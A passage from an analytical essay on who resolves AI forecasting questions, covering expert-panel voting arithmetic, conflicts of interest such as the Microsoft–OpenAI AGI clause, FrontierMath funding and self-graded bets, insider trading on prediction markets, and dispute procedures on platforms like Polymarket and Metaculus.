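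With three members, the majority is right if all three are right, which has probability *p*³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*). The total is

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

Subtracting *p* gives the improvement over a single member, *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1). This is positive whenever *p* is between one half and one, but never very large.

| Accuracy of each member | Three members | Five members | Eleven members |
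|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% | 98.8% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 75.3% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 24.7% |

So three fairly good judges make a noticeably better one, while three mediocre judges remain mediocre.

The assumption most likely to fail is that panel members judge independently. If all three members are right 80% of the time but always make the same mistakes, the panel is also right 80% of the time, no better than a single member. If they share a single judgement in half of all cases and judge independently in the rest, the panel is right 84.8% of the time, which is half the gain that full independence would give. Experts on an AI panel would probably read the same announcement, watch the same video and look at the same benchmark scores. For example, one person who checked Kevin Weil's post about the Erdős problems with the owner of the problem list would have avoided a mistake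 that three experts relying on the post would all have made.

### One member who always votes Yes

Now suppose that one of the three members has already decided to vote Yes, and that the other two vote independently and are each right 80% of the time. If the correct answer is Yes, the panel is right 96% of the time, because it fails only in the 4% of cases where both of the others are wrong. If the correct answer is No, the panel is right only 64% of the time, because both of the others have to be right to outvote the fixed member.

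A single honest expert would recognise a true No 80% of the time, so this panel is worse than one expert at rejecting a false claim. If a system has a 30% chance of qualifying, a majority Yes from three honest members raises that chance to 79%, and a Yes from a single honest expert raises it to 63%. A Yes from the panel with the fixed member raises it only to 53%.

The Metaculus clause makes a fixed vote more dangerous because the author also picks the other members. An author determined to get a Yes would need just one ally. If the true answer is No and each expert has an independent 20% chance of wrongly believing it is Yes, a group of ten experts has an 89% chance of including at least one who believes that. The author could find that person by reading the experts' online posts.

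The words "in good faith" rule out that kind of search, but an honest author may still pick experts he respects, and people tend to respect those who share their views. If one of the two experts always votes with the author, the other's vote can't change the result, so the panel is exactly as accurate as the author alone.

Kurzweil and Kapor's committee handles this better. If each bettor's representative always voted for their own side, the two votes would cancel and the third member would decide. If that member were right 80% of the time, whether the true answer was Yes or No, the committee would be too. It would be no more accurate than one neutral judge, but its mistakes wouldn't favour either side.

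### Do experts agree?

Condorcet's theorem assumes that a question has a correct answer. But experts sometimes disagree because they interpret the question differently, as Ethan Mollick and the Metaculus administrators did with the Turing test condition in the easier question. Adding more experts would show which interpretation is more popular, but it wouldn't settle which is right.

There is little direct evidence on how often experts agree that an AI system meets a stated criterion, but their forecasts vary widely. Murphy and colleagues asked LEAP's members whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize) by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and a quarter put it below 30%. Across all the questions where experts could express uncertainty, differences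 between experts accounted for 51% of the variation, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest. Forecasting is harder than judging a system that already exists, so a panel would probably agree more often than these forecasters did. Murphy and colleagues also found no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, so choosing one member from each profession wouldn't reliably balance a panel's opinions.

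Experts also tend to change their views together. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews surveys of AI researchers in which the median date for AGI moved from 2061, in results published in 2018, to 2047, in a 2023 survey. At least one of those medians must be wrong by seven years or more, and a panel drawn from the same respondents would have shared the error.

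Peer review offers a closer comparison. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent about a tenth of the submitted papers to two separate committees, which disagreed on 23% of them. If each committee had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 38%, so the experts did better than chance, but not by a wide margin. Whether a paper deserves acceptance is a vaguer question than whether a robot has assembled a car, but it may not be much vaguer than whether a system is "unified" or a demonstration is "sufficiently similar".

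### Predicting the judges

When experts decide a question, forecasters have to predict how those experts will judge. The creator of Manifold's "weak AGI" market wrote that he basically expected the technology to qualify by the end of 2025, but bet on No because he doubted that industry experts would recognise it. His bet pushed the price down, which would have misled anyone who read the price as a forecast of AI progress.

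One LEAP question has the same problem in a subtler form. In December 2030, the institute will ask the panel's members whether AI progress best matches a "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" scenario, and forecasters predict the percentage who will choose each. Suppose a forecaster thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance, and expects 90% of the members to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it if it doesn't. The forecaster's best prediction for "rapid" is then 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 15%, or 30%, although they think rapid progress has only a 20% chance.

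The experts' average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then changed the wording after readers pointed out that the question asked for a share of panellists. With the invented figures above, an answer of 23% would correspond to a believed chance of only about 11%. Nobody can make that conversion for the real survey, partly because at least one respondent admitted answering the simpler question. The institute had a reasonable motive for wording the question this way, since it can score a prediction about a survey but has no agreed way to score a prediction of "rapid progress".

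### When the question has several parts

A majority can also contradict itself. Suppose that the three members of the Metaculus panel judge a system on each of the four tasks:

| Member | Conversation | Model car | Exams | Programming | All four? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| First expert | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second expert | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
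| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

The system passes every task if the members vote on each one separately, but fails if they vote on the whole question. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox, because courts with several judges run into it. The clause doesn't specify which procedure to use, so the author could decide the outcome by choosing one, even if no member changes their mind about the evidence.

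LEAP's Millennium Prize question has a similar difficulty. If the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, credibly reports an AI-assisted solution, five mathematicians in the field will vote on the compound statement that the AI-assisted part is "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI".

That vote could be hard for a result like OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. About 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours, coordinated by mathematicians who didn't contribute as subject experts, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). The result is clearly important, but its originality is more open to dispute because Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported questions about unpublished research by outside mathematicians. The statement also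 gives no time limit for judging whether people could have produced the proof without AI, so a mathematician who thinks humans would have needed another thirty years could honestly vote either way.

The five panel members may never vote, because the question for the end of 2027 resolves No by default if the Clay Institute hasn't reported a solution by then. The prizes were still unclaimed in early December 2026.

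### How to build a better panel

The simplest improvement is to name the members before forecasting starts, as Metaculus's Resolution Councils do. A question's author then can't choose experts for their views on a particular system. But members who are known in advance are easier to lobby. A question may also stay open for ten years, during which members may retire, die or join an AI company, so the criteria should name substitutes or specify who appoints them.

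Choosing judges at random makes lobbying harder. The AI Forecasting Resolution Council's organisers suggested recruiting any number of judges and randomly choosing who would vote on each case. Suppose a pool of 20 experts includes four who would always vote Yes. A random panel of three would include two or more of them only 9% of the time, whereas a question author who knew who they were could always pick two. A random draw doesn't correct a biased pool, so someone other than the question author should assemble it.

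Adding members weakens the effect of a fixed vote, and requiring more than a simple majority makes a false Yes much rarer. In the table, every member without a fixed vote is right 80% of the time and makes mistakes independently of the others.

| Panel and rule | Recognises a true Yes | Recognises a true No |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | 80% | 80% |
| Three, majority | 90% | 90% |
| Three, majority, one always votes Yes | 96% | 64% |
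| Five, majority, one always votes Yes | 97% | 82% |
| Three, unanimous | 51% | 99% |
| Three, unanimous, one always votes Yes | 64% | 96% |
| Five, at least four must agree | 74% | 99% |

None of these rules helps much against mistakes that the whole panel shares. Written reasons can help, especially if each member writes them before hearing from the others. They can show that every member relied on the same press release, or that two members rejected a system on different grounds. They also let outsiders point out factual errors. But writing them takes time, and experts working for a symbolic fee may not want to defend a vote in public.

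A supermajority rule suits questions that ask for a date better than questions with a deadline. If a question has a deadline, it resolves No when fewer than four of the five panelists vote Yes, and that No may well be false. The general-AI question asks for a date, so a No vote leaves it open. If the panel accepts the same system in a second vote a year later, the recorded date is the same as if it had voted Yes at once. Requiring unanimity for this question would mostly delay the scoring, and it would cut the chance of a false Yes in a single vote from about 10% to under 1%.

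## Who has a stake in the ruling?

A panel member who always votes Yes may be stubborn, or may stand to gain from a Yes ruling. Developers, test makers, bettors and traders can all profit from rulings they can influence.

Someone who is supposed to judge fairly has a conflict of interest if they also want a particular answer. Showing that they ruled wrongly still requires comparing the ruling with the criteria and the facts, and a judge with no stake can also rule wrongly. Conflicts are easy to find in AI because many of the people who understand a system best work for its developer or a competitor, but it is much harder to find proof that a conflict changed a ruling.

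### What AGI was worth to Microsoft and OpenAI

For almost seven years, a declaration that AGI had arrived could have moved a great deal of money between two companies. In July 2019 OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, as Willison (2026) records in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. The companies then changed the provision several times:

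| Terms | Who would decide | What a declaration would end | Who gained from an early one | Who gained from a late one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board | Microsoft's rights to the new technology | OpenAI | Microsoft |
| 2023, as reported | OpenAI's board, using a profit test | Microsoft's exclusive rights | OpenAI | Microsoft |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Revenue payments, research rights and some cloud exclusivity | OpenAI | Mostly Microsoft |
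| April 2026 | Nobody | No payments | Neither, under the published terms | Neither, under the published terms |

The 2019 contract between Microsoft and OpenAI became public in 2026 as a court exhibit. It defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). OpenAI's charter uses almost the same wording, which works well enough in a mission statement but is too vague to resolve a forecasting question.

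OpenAI's board therefore had a lot of discretion under a contract to which OpenAI was a party. The main safeguard was that the board ran a nonprofit and most of its members had no financial stake in the company. That safeguard looked weaker after November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days. Three directors left, and Microsoft gained a non-voting observer's seat. Microsoft had also paid only a fraction of the $10 billion it had promised, according to the *Musk v. Altman complaint* (2024), from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. If OpenAI needed the rest of the money, its board had a reason not to take away what Microsoft was paying for.

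This account of a conflict is plausible. But the board never announced a ruling on AGI either way, and its silence was a mistake only if one of OpenAI's systems already met the definition.

The profit test came with Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030* describes an added definition called "Sufficient AGI". Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board determined that its AI could generate the maximum profits investors were entitled to. Those profits came to about $100 billion, according to documents The Information reported on in December 2024.

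The profit test still required judgment, even though a profit figure sounds more objective than "most economically valuable work", because the technology only had to be *capable* of earning the money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI makes its first annual profit of $5 billion in 2029 and doubles it every year, so that its total profits pass $100 billion in 2033. The board could have declared in 2030 that the technology was capable of this, and Microsoft could have replied that the forecast was too optimistic. The 2029 starting date is realistic, because The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* reported that OpenAI didn't expect an annual profit before then. It also cited a source who said that Microsoft would keep access to whatever OpenAI developed by 2030, AGI or not. If so, an early declaration was worth less to OpenAI than the public argument suggested.

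Altman suggested that AGI was within sight. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called this "AGI hype" and said the real test would be 10% annual growth in the world economy, which would double output roughly every seven years. Each man's opinion suited his own company's side of the contract, but that doesn't make either opinion insincere or show which was right.

In October 2025, *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, which took the final decision away from the company's board. OpenAI would stop paying Microsoft a share of its revenue once the panel confirmed AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel confirmed AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. It would keep its rights to models and products through 2032,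 including those developed after AGI.

OpenAI was paying Microsoft 20% of its revenue, so a declaration of AGI verified by the panel would have saved OpenAI roughly $2 billion on every $10 billion of revenue, at Microsoft's expense. Microsoft also owned about 27% of OpenAI. If OpenAI kept the $2 billion, that stake would have offset about $540 million of Microsoft's loss, leaving it about $1.46 billion worse off. But Microsoft also had a reason to want an earlier declaration, because until one was verified, it faced limits on the computing power it could use to develop AGI with OpenAI's technology.

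The panel would act only after OpenAI declared that it had achieved AGI. It could reject a false claim, which protected Microsoft, but it had no publicly stated power to examine a system that OpenAI preferred not to declare. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* noted that the companies hadn't disclosed the panel's members or criteria. Without those details, outsiders couldn't judge how independent the panel would be.

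On 27 February 2026, when OpenAI announced new investors and partners, it issued a joint statement with Microsoft. In Microsoft's copy, the companies confirmed that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. That arrangement ended two months later. In *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*, OpenAI (2026) said that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft's licence would run to 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in effect.

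When Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" in September 2026, declaring AGI would no longer have freed OpenAI from payments or needed a panel's approval, but it could still have attracted customers and investors. It is unclear whether the contract change made an official announcement more likely, because it removed both a reward for declaring AGI and the risk that a panel would publicly reject the claim. Although the wording of Kalshi's OpenAI market stayed the same, someone who bought a share in it on 3 April was predicting the company's behaviour under a contract that would change on 27 April.

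### Musk asks a court to decide

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman, filed on 29 February 2024, was the closest anyone came to getting an outside ruling on the contract. Musk had helped found OpenAI in 2015 and left in 2018. Among other things, he asked the court to determine that GPT-4 was AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence, and to rule the same way on Q*, an OpenAI project known only from press reports.

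The complaint cited GPT-4's exam results, including a score in the 90th percentile on a bar exam and 77% on an advanced sommelier test. It also quoted Microsoft researchers who thought GPT-4 could reasonably be considered an "early (yet still incomplete)" version of AGI. Their opinion carries some weight because Microsoft stood to lose if GPT-4 qualified as AGI. But the word "incomplete" somewhat weakens Musk's case, and good exam results fall well short of showing that GPT-4 outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

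The complaint also predicted that OpenAI's new board would have "every reason to delay" a finding of AGI and would put it off indefinitely. Musk had a conflict of interest too, because in 2023 he had founded xAI, a competitor that could benefit if OpenAI had to share its technology or lost its main partner.

AFP's *Elon Musk drops lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2024) reports that Musk dropped the case in June 2024 without giving a reason. He sued again in federal court that August. In the new complaint, which appears in HackerNoon's *Musk Challenges Legality of OpenAI's Microsoft Deal* (2024), he first asked the court to cancel Microsoft's licence. If the licence was valid, he asked the court to rule that GPT-4 and two later versions, GPT-4T and GPT-4o, were AGI.

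No court has given that ruling. On 18 May 2026, a jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The judge agreed and dismissed his remaining claims, which concerned OpenAI's charitable purpose and unjust enrichment. The jury didn't consider whether those claims had merit or whether GPT-4 was AGI.

A court has advantages as a resolver because the judge has no stake in the answer, both sides present evidence, and the court can compel a company to hand over documents it would never publish. But a court decides only what the case requires. When the verdict came, GPT-4 was three years old, and the companies had abandoned the AGI clause three weeks earlier. The lawsuit documents the parties' competing interests in detail, but it doesn't show that anyone misclassified GPT-4.

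### Who pays for the test?

A company can also influence a ruling by paying for the test the resolver will use. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark on which it announced o3's score in December 2024. It commissioned 300 problems from Epoch AI, owned them, and had access to most of the problems and solutions.

Epoch AI introduced the benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI. It acknowledged the company's support in a revised version of its paper on 20 December, the day of the o3 announcement. Some mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known about the arrangement and complained. In January 2025 Epoch AI explained that its contract had prevented it from disclosing OpenAI's role until around the launch of o3, and admitted that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors.

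OpenAI could have used its access to train a model on the problems, which would have made the score nearly worthless. It could also have used the answers to choose the model's settings or supporting software, which would have helped less but been harder to detect. Epoch AI said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. This is better than no agreement, but outsiders can't inspect it because it was verbal.

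Epoch AI promised to give future contributors clearer information about funding and access to data. It also created a held-out set of about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI wouldn't receive. If a model does much better on the shared problems than on the held-out ones, it may have learned from the solutions.

Fifty held-out problems can reveal only a large leak. Suppose a model can solve about a quarter of the problems without leaked answers, and Epoch AI tests it on 240 shared problems and 50 held-out ones. Even with no leak, the two scores would differ by chance, and the standard error of the difference would be √(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/240 + 1/50)), or about 6.7 percentage points. By the usual 95% standard, the gap would need to be about 13 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. If leaked answers added 5 points to the shared score, probably nobody would notice. The comparison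 also assumes that both sets are equally difficult.

The FrontierMath episode shows a conflict of interest and a failure to disclose it, but not that OpenAI trained on the answers or that Epoch AI skewed a score. Epoch AI later published a score for the released o3 that was less than half of what OpenAI, its funder, had announced. This is some evidence of Epoch AI's independence, because a test maker that wanted to please OpenAI could have withheld the result.

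The funding matters because LEAP's organisers rely on Epoch AI's reports to resolve their FrontierMath questions. Forecasters who answer those questions are therefore trusting the forecasting institute, Epoch AI and, to some extent, OpenAI's promise about the problems it can see.

### When a bettor marks the answers

Scott Alexander judged one of his own bets, and his first ruling was wrong. In 2022 he bet a reader called Vitor that image generators would soon be able to follow complicated instructions. They agreed on five prompts, including an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat, and a 3D picture of an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick. For Alexander to win, an AI had to get at least three of the five scenes right in every detail by June 2025. It could make ten images for each prompt, and only one had to be correct.

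In September 2022, about three months after making the bet, Alexander announced that he had won. He had obtained images from Imagen, a Google model that the public couldn't use. Because Google didn't let Imagen draw people, he had replaced the humans in the prompts with robots. He judged three of the scenes correct.

Many readers disagreed about both the substitution and the details of the pictures. The head of a data-labelling company then had his workers grade the images, and they ruled against Alexander, who withdrew his claim and agreed to wait. In the summer of 2025, after OpenAI's GPT-4o had produced much better pictures, the independent writer Gwern Branwen acted as judge and agreed that Alexander had won.

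In this case Alexander had a conflict of interest, and his ruling didn't hold up under outside review. He had money and pride at stake, and he chose the model, changed the prompts and judged the results. That doesn't show bad faith. He may simply have seen what he hoped to see, and he published the images, which let readers object.

The ten attempts made the grader's leniency unusually important. Suppose a strict grader would accept 5% of a model's images and a lenient one 15%, and that each image is an independent attempt:

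| Share of images the grader accepts | Chance of a success on one prompt | Chance of at least three successes in five |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 32% |
| 10% | 65% | 77% |
| 15% | 80% | 94% |

The two graders disagree about only one image in ten, but the strict one will probably rule No and the lenient one will almost certainly rule Yes. When the rule takes the best of many attempts, even a slight bias in the judge can change the outcome.

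Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, also graded the answers in his own bet. In January 2023 he reported that ChatGPT had earned a D on one of his midterms. He then bet Matthew Barnett, the forecaster who wrote the Metaculus question about Kurzweil's Turing test, that no AI would earn As on at least five of six of his exams by January 2029. Caplan was known for never having lost a public bet, so he had a reputation to protect as well as money.

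About two months later, GPT-4 took the same midterm. Caplan gave it 73 points out of 100, an A in his class. The bet required five exams, so this one couldn't settle it, but Caplan had an obvious conflict of interest and room to mark lower. He could have taken a few points off the written answers for vague reasoning, or set a higher boundary for an A. Instead he reported the grade and said the result had surprised him. There is no sign that the conflict affected the mark.

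A ruling against the judge's own interest deserves extra trust. Suppose a judge profits from No, and the right answer is equally likely to be Yes or No. Because of self-interest, the judge recognises only 60% of true Yes cases, and wrongly rules Yes in 5% of true No cases. The judge's Yes rulings are then right 92% of the time, compared with only 70% for No rulings. Barnett could reasonably accept an A from Caplan without checking the paper, but he might want a second opinion on a B.

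The same reasoning supports Manifold's rule that Paul Christiano could settle the Olympiad market by acknowledging that an AI had won gold, since that would count against his own forecast. It does not extend to creators who hold shares in their own markets. The creator of the "weak AGI" market had bet on No, so a No ruling from him would have deserved a closer look, even though he had disclosed the bet. On Polymarket, the token holders who vote on disputes can also have money on the result.

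### Traders who already know

Employees of AI companies know things forecasters are trying to guess, such as when a model will come out and how well it did on internal tests. The Information reported that companies were scrambling to stop employees from using confidential information to bet, and that bets on OpenAI's latest model had reached nearly $10 million in a single week.

In February 2026, WIRED reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential information to trade on prediction markets, including Polymarket. OpenAI's policy bars employees from using such information for personal gain. The company didn't identify the employee or the trades, so outsiders can't tell which markets were affected.

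In another case, a Polymarket trader called AlphaRaccoon got 22 of 23 questions right about Google's most popular searches of the year and made $1 million, according to *Mantic Monday*, a column on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. Alexander thinks the trader basically has to be a Google insider, but this is unproven and nobody has found out who it is.

We can't tell skill or inside knowledge from luck by the number of correct answers alone; we also need the prices that AlphaRaccoon paid. If every question had been a coin toss, a trader would get at least 22 right only about once in 350,000 attempts. But someone who bet only on favourites, each with a 90% chance, would do so about 32% of the time. The size of the profit, and what Alexander calls a history of implausibly good results on Google questions, make the suspicion reasonable. Even if it is correct, the questions resolved properly,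 and the harm fell on the people who took the other side of the bets.

Traders can make unusually good bets without a leak from an insider. Twelve hours before the announcement of the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize, a large bet raised the price for the eventual winner, María Corina Machado, from 4% to 73%. Observers suspected an insider, but a later interview with the apparent trader was consistent with someone having found a draft of the announcement in a nonpublic part of the Nobel website. AI companies also prepare web pages before they launch a model, so a patient outsider might find those pages before the launch.

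### Is inside information good for forecasts?

Alexander argues that insider trading "should only increase accuracy", which is bad for other traders but good for people who want information. The Nobel market supports him, since anyone who relied on the price was much better informed after the suspicious bet than before it. On Metaculus's baseline score, a forecast of 4% for the eventual winner would lose 364 points, while a forecast of 73% would earn 55. The public might well benefit if an OpenAI employee's bet revealed that a dangerous system was about to launch.

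This benefit has a drawback that economists have studied for decades. Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom's *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market with Heterogeneously Informed Traders* (1985) models a dealer who can't tell insiders from ordinary customers. Suppose an event has a 50% chance, 10% of the dealer's customers know the answer, and the rest buy or sell at random. If the answer is Yes, 55% of customers will want to buy, and if it is No, 45% will. A request to buy therefore raises the probability of Yes to 55%, and a request to sell lowers it to 45%.

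To avoid losing money, the dealer has to sell at 55 cents or more and buy at 45 cents or less. If 40% of the customers are insiders, the prices become 70 cents and 30 cents. An ordinary trader who buys and immediately sells back then loses 40 cents a share. Many would stop trading, and insiders would have fewer people to trade with and less reason to reveal what they know. So although a little inside information may help a market, a lot of it may drive most traders away.

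The accuracy argument also assumes that the trader knows about the event but doesn't cause it. On a call with investors, Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said that he had been following a prediction market on which words the company would use. He then recited five of them, including "Bitcoin" and "Staking". He presumably didn't do it for the money, since the market was worth about $50,000 and he was worth about $10 billion. He later called it trolling. Each word had been said, so resolving it as Yes was correct, but the prices were no longer very informative about Coinbase's business.

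In a more serious case, Polymarket had a question on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad, to be resolved using maps from the Institute for the Study of War. A few hours before the resolution, someone edited the map to show a Russian advance that had not happened. Polymarket resolved the question Yes, and the advance then disappeared from the map. The institute called the edit "unapproved" and dismissed a staff member. Alexander estimates that whoever was behind it probably made several hundred thousand dollars.

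The Myrnohrad ruling followed the named source but was factually wrong. The evidence about motive is weaker, because nobody has publicly connected the staff member to the winning bets. In the FrontierMath case, the conflict of interest was certain, but nobody has shown that a result was false.

Anyone who knew about the map edit and bet on Yes would have made the price a better forecast of the ruling but a worse forecast of the war. AI markets could be manipulated in the same way. Kalshi's AGI market depends on the exact words of a company's announcement, so an employee drafting a press release could change "we are approaching AGI" to "we have achieved AGI" and settle the market without improving the system. Someone who maintains a benchmark's public leaderboard could briefly enter a false score, and neither act would give the public useful information about AI.

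Kalshi tries to prevent this with two bans, which appear in the listing on Solflare. Employees of the resolution sources may not trade on the contract, and neither may anyone with material nonpublic information. The first ban covers journalists at the listed news outlets. It also appears to cover employees of whichever company makes the announcement, because the list of sources includes the "company" itself.

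These rules work only if someone enforces them. Kalshi has to know its customers' identities because it is a regulated US exchange. Polymarket's traders have often used anonymous cryptocurrency wallets, as the search for AlphaRaccoon shows. Neither ban is easy to enforce against an employee who tips off a friend.

### Which safeguards would help?

The usual remedies solve different problems:

| Safeguard | What it can prevent | What can get past it |
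|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Readers mistaking an interested source for a neutral one | The bias itself |
| Recusal | People ruling on their own bets | Friendship, reputation and professional rivalry |
| Position limits | Very large profits from one account | Long shots and multiple accounts |
| Outside graders | Lenient marking by an interested party | Graders who depend on that party for work |
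| Held-out questions | A model memorising the answers | Small leaks, or a test that favours one system |

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, and it would have spared Epoch AI most of its trouble. But it can backfire if people treat it as sufficient. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Participants estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The participants discounted the advice, but not by enough, so their estimates were worse than without the disclosure. Readers face the same problem when an AI company discloses that it funded a benchmark, because they still don't know how much to discount the result.

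Recusal works well when somebody else can do the job. Alexander could easily have asked Gwern to judge the first set of pictures as well as the last. Caplan was harder to replace because the bet was about his own standards. He could instead have asked an assistant to type up the AI's answers, mix them with his students' and remove the names, then graded them himself without knowing which paper could cost him money. This wouldn't work for a very distinctive writing style, and ChatGPT's style in 2023 was fairly easy to recognise.

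Outside graders also need some independence from the people who hire them. If a company can pick different graders next year, the current ones have some reason to keep it happy. There is no evidence that the former medalists OpenAI recruited to mark its Olympiad proofs were too generous. A forecasting site could weaken the incentive to please the company by choosing the graders itself and charging the company the same fee whatever the score.

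Position limits reduce the reward for cheating, but a cap on how much a trader can spend still allows large profits on unlikely events. PredictIt, a US political prediction market, long limited each trader to $850 per contract. At a price of 73 cents, $850 buys about 1,160 shares, for a profit of roughly $310 if they pay out. At 4 cents, it buys 21,250 shares, for a profit of $20,400. Insiders do best on events that everyone else considers unlikely, so a limit on the possible profit would make more sense. Even a generous profit limit would deter most people from risking a well-paid job at an AI company, provided that they couldn't open several accounts.

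Held-out questions help protect a score without anyone having to judge motives. They work best if the developer sees neither the questions nor the answers, which is hard to arrange when the model runs on the developer's own servers, as with ARC Prize's "semi-private" tasks. If the model's weights are public, the test maker can keep the questions private by running the model on its own computers. Otherwise, it can replace the questions after each major test, though writing 50 research-level mathematics problems every few months is slow and expensive.

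## What happens when a ruling is contested?

Forecasters will sometimes think a ruling is wrong, even when the resolver has nothing to gain from it. Their options then depend mostly on the platform.

### Where to take a complaint

On Metaculus, forecasters object by tagging the administrators in a comment. Metaculus asks for stronger evidence if nobody raised the problem while the question was open, so objecting early helps. Administrators can clarify an open question, but a clarification may hurt forecasters who reasonably read the text another way. Administrators are therefore most willing to clarify when the question is new, when its criteria conflict, or when they can add detail without changing the meaning much.

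If no ruling would be fair, the administrators leave the question unscored. They call it ambiguous when the facts are too unclear, and annulled when the facts are clear but the question didn't cover them. Before April 2023 they used "ambiguous" for both, which is presumably why the question about the discontinued Loebner Prize is labeled ambiguous.

One question asked whether Facebook would add a feature before 2026 that explains its news feed recommendations. Facebook had already added one before the question opened, so the question resolved as ambiguous. A question about the first AI to do something could fail in the same way if a company revealed that an internal model had done it a year earlier.

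Metaculus also annuls questions that have no realistic way to resolve No. Suppose a question asks whether some company secretly had a qualifying system in 2026. A leaked document could prove that one did, but nobody could prove that none did. Forecasts would be scored only if the question resolved Yes, so a forecaster would do best by answering close to 100%, whatever they believed.

On Manifold, traders usually argue with the market's creator in the comments, and moderators can step in if the creator disappears or makes a clearly wrong ruling. On Kalshi, according to Astral Codex Ten, a staff member with good judgement decides whether events satisfy the contract's criteria. Even a simple word like "perform" can be difficult to judge. *It's Not on the House*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, describes a Kalshi market in which traders bet millions of dollars on who would perform at the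 Super Bowl, then disagreed about whether the rapper Cardi B had performed.

| Platform | Who rules first | How to object | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Administrators | Tag them in a comment | Administrators |
| Manifold | Usually the market's creator | Argue with the creator, then ask a moderator | Moderators |
| Kalshi | Staff | Complain to the company | Kalshi, unless a regulator or court intervenes |
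| Polymarket | Anyone who posts a bond | Post an equal bond | Holders of the UMA token |

### How a Polymarket dispute works

Polymarket's international platform leaves disputes to UMA, a separate cryptocurrency project whose token holders vote on the answer. (Its newer US platform doesn't use these votes.) Polymarket describes the procedure as follows:

1. Someone proposes an answer and posts a bond, typically $750.
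2. For two hours, anyone can dispute the answer by posting the same amount. If nobody does, the market resolves, and the proposer gets the bond back plus a reward.
3. A dispute starts a second round, with a new proposal and another chance to object.
4. If someone disputes the second proposal too, the traders debate for 24 to 48 hours, and UMA's token holders then vote for about 48 hours.

A disputed market takes four to six days in all to resolve. Besides Yes and No, voters can choose "too early" or, rarely, a 50–50 split that pays half to each side. Someone who proposed Yes an hour before a company published its benchmark score would lose the bond for proposing too early, even if the score was high enough.

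The winner of a dispute gets back their own bond plus half the loser's, according to an older Polymarket help page. With $750 bonds, a disputer with no other interest would gain $375 or lose $750, so disputing is worthwhile only if they are more than two-thirds sure of winning. For a trader who would also collect $10,000 from a reversal, it is worthwhile if the chance of winning is above about 7%. Traders with a lot of money in a market therefore have a good reason to dispute rulings that are probably correct.

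Polymarket can publish "additional context" while a market is open or in dispute, but this context cannot change the question's fundamental intent. UMA voters are supposed to consider it, and in practice they pay close attention to it. After Polymarket clarified a market about a conversation between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, dozens of voters switched sides and the market resolved No, as the clarification had indicated.

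### Why token holders are supposed to tell the truth

To vote, holders must stake their tokens by locking them in UMA's system. According to UMA's *FAQs*, they have 24 hours to submit a hidden vote and another 24 to reveal it. An answer wins if holders of at least 65% of all staked tokens choose it and voters use at least 5 million tokens in total. Anyone who votes for a losing answer, or doesn't vote, loses 0.1% of their stake, and those who voted for the winning answer share the lost tokens.

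A voter who has staked 10,000 tokens loses 10 of them by voting for the losing side. If voters holding 90% of the stake choose one side and those holding 10% choose the other, each voter on the winning side with 10,000 tokens gains about 1.1. If Yes will win with probability *q*, a vote for Yes loses the 10 tokens with probability 1 − *q* and a vote for No loses them with probability *q*, so the voter should choose Yes whenever *q* is above one half. The voter's own opinion about the facts matters only as evidence of how everyone else will vote.

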